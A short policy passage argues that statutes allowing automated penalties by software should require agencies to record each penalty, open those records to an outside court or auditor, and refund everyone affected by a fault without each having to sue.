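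Even a good permission system would need a way to compensate people for errors. In a country of 100 million, software that wrongly accused one person in a million each day would make 36,500 false accusations a year. Repealing the statute would stop new false accusations but would not compensate those already accused. Each statute should require the agency to record every automated penalty, open those records to a court or auditor outside the executive, and refund everyone affected by a fault without waiting for each of them to sue.
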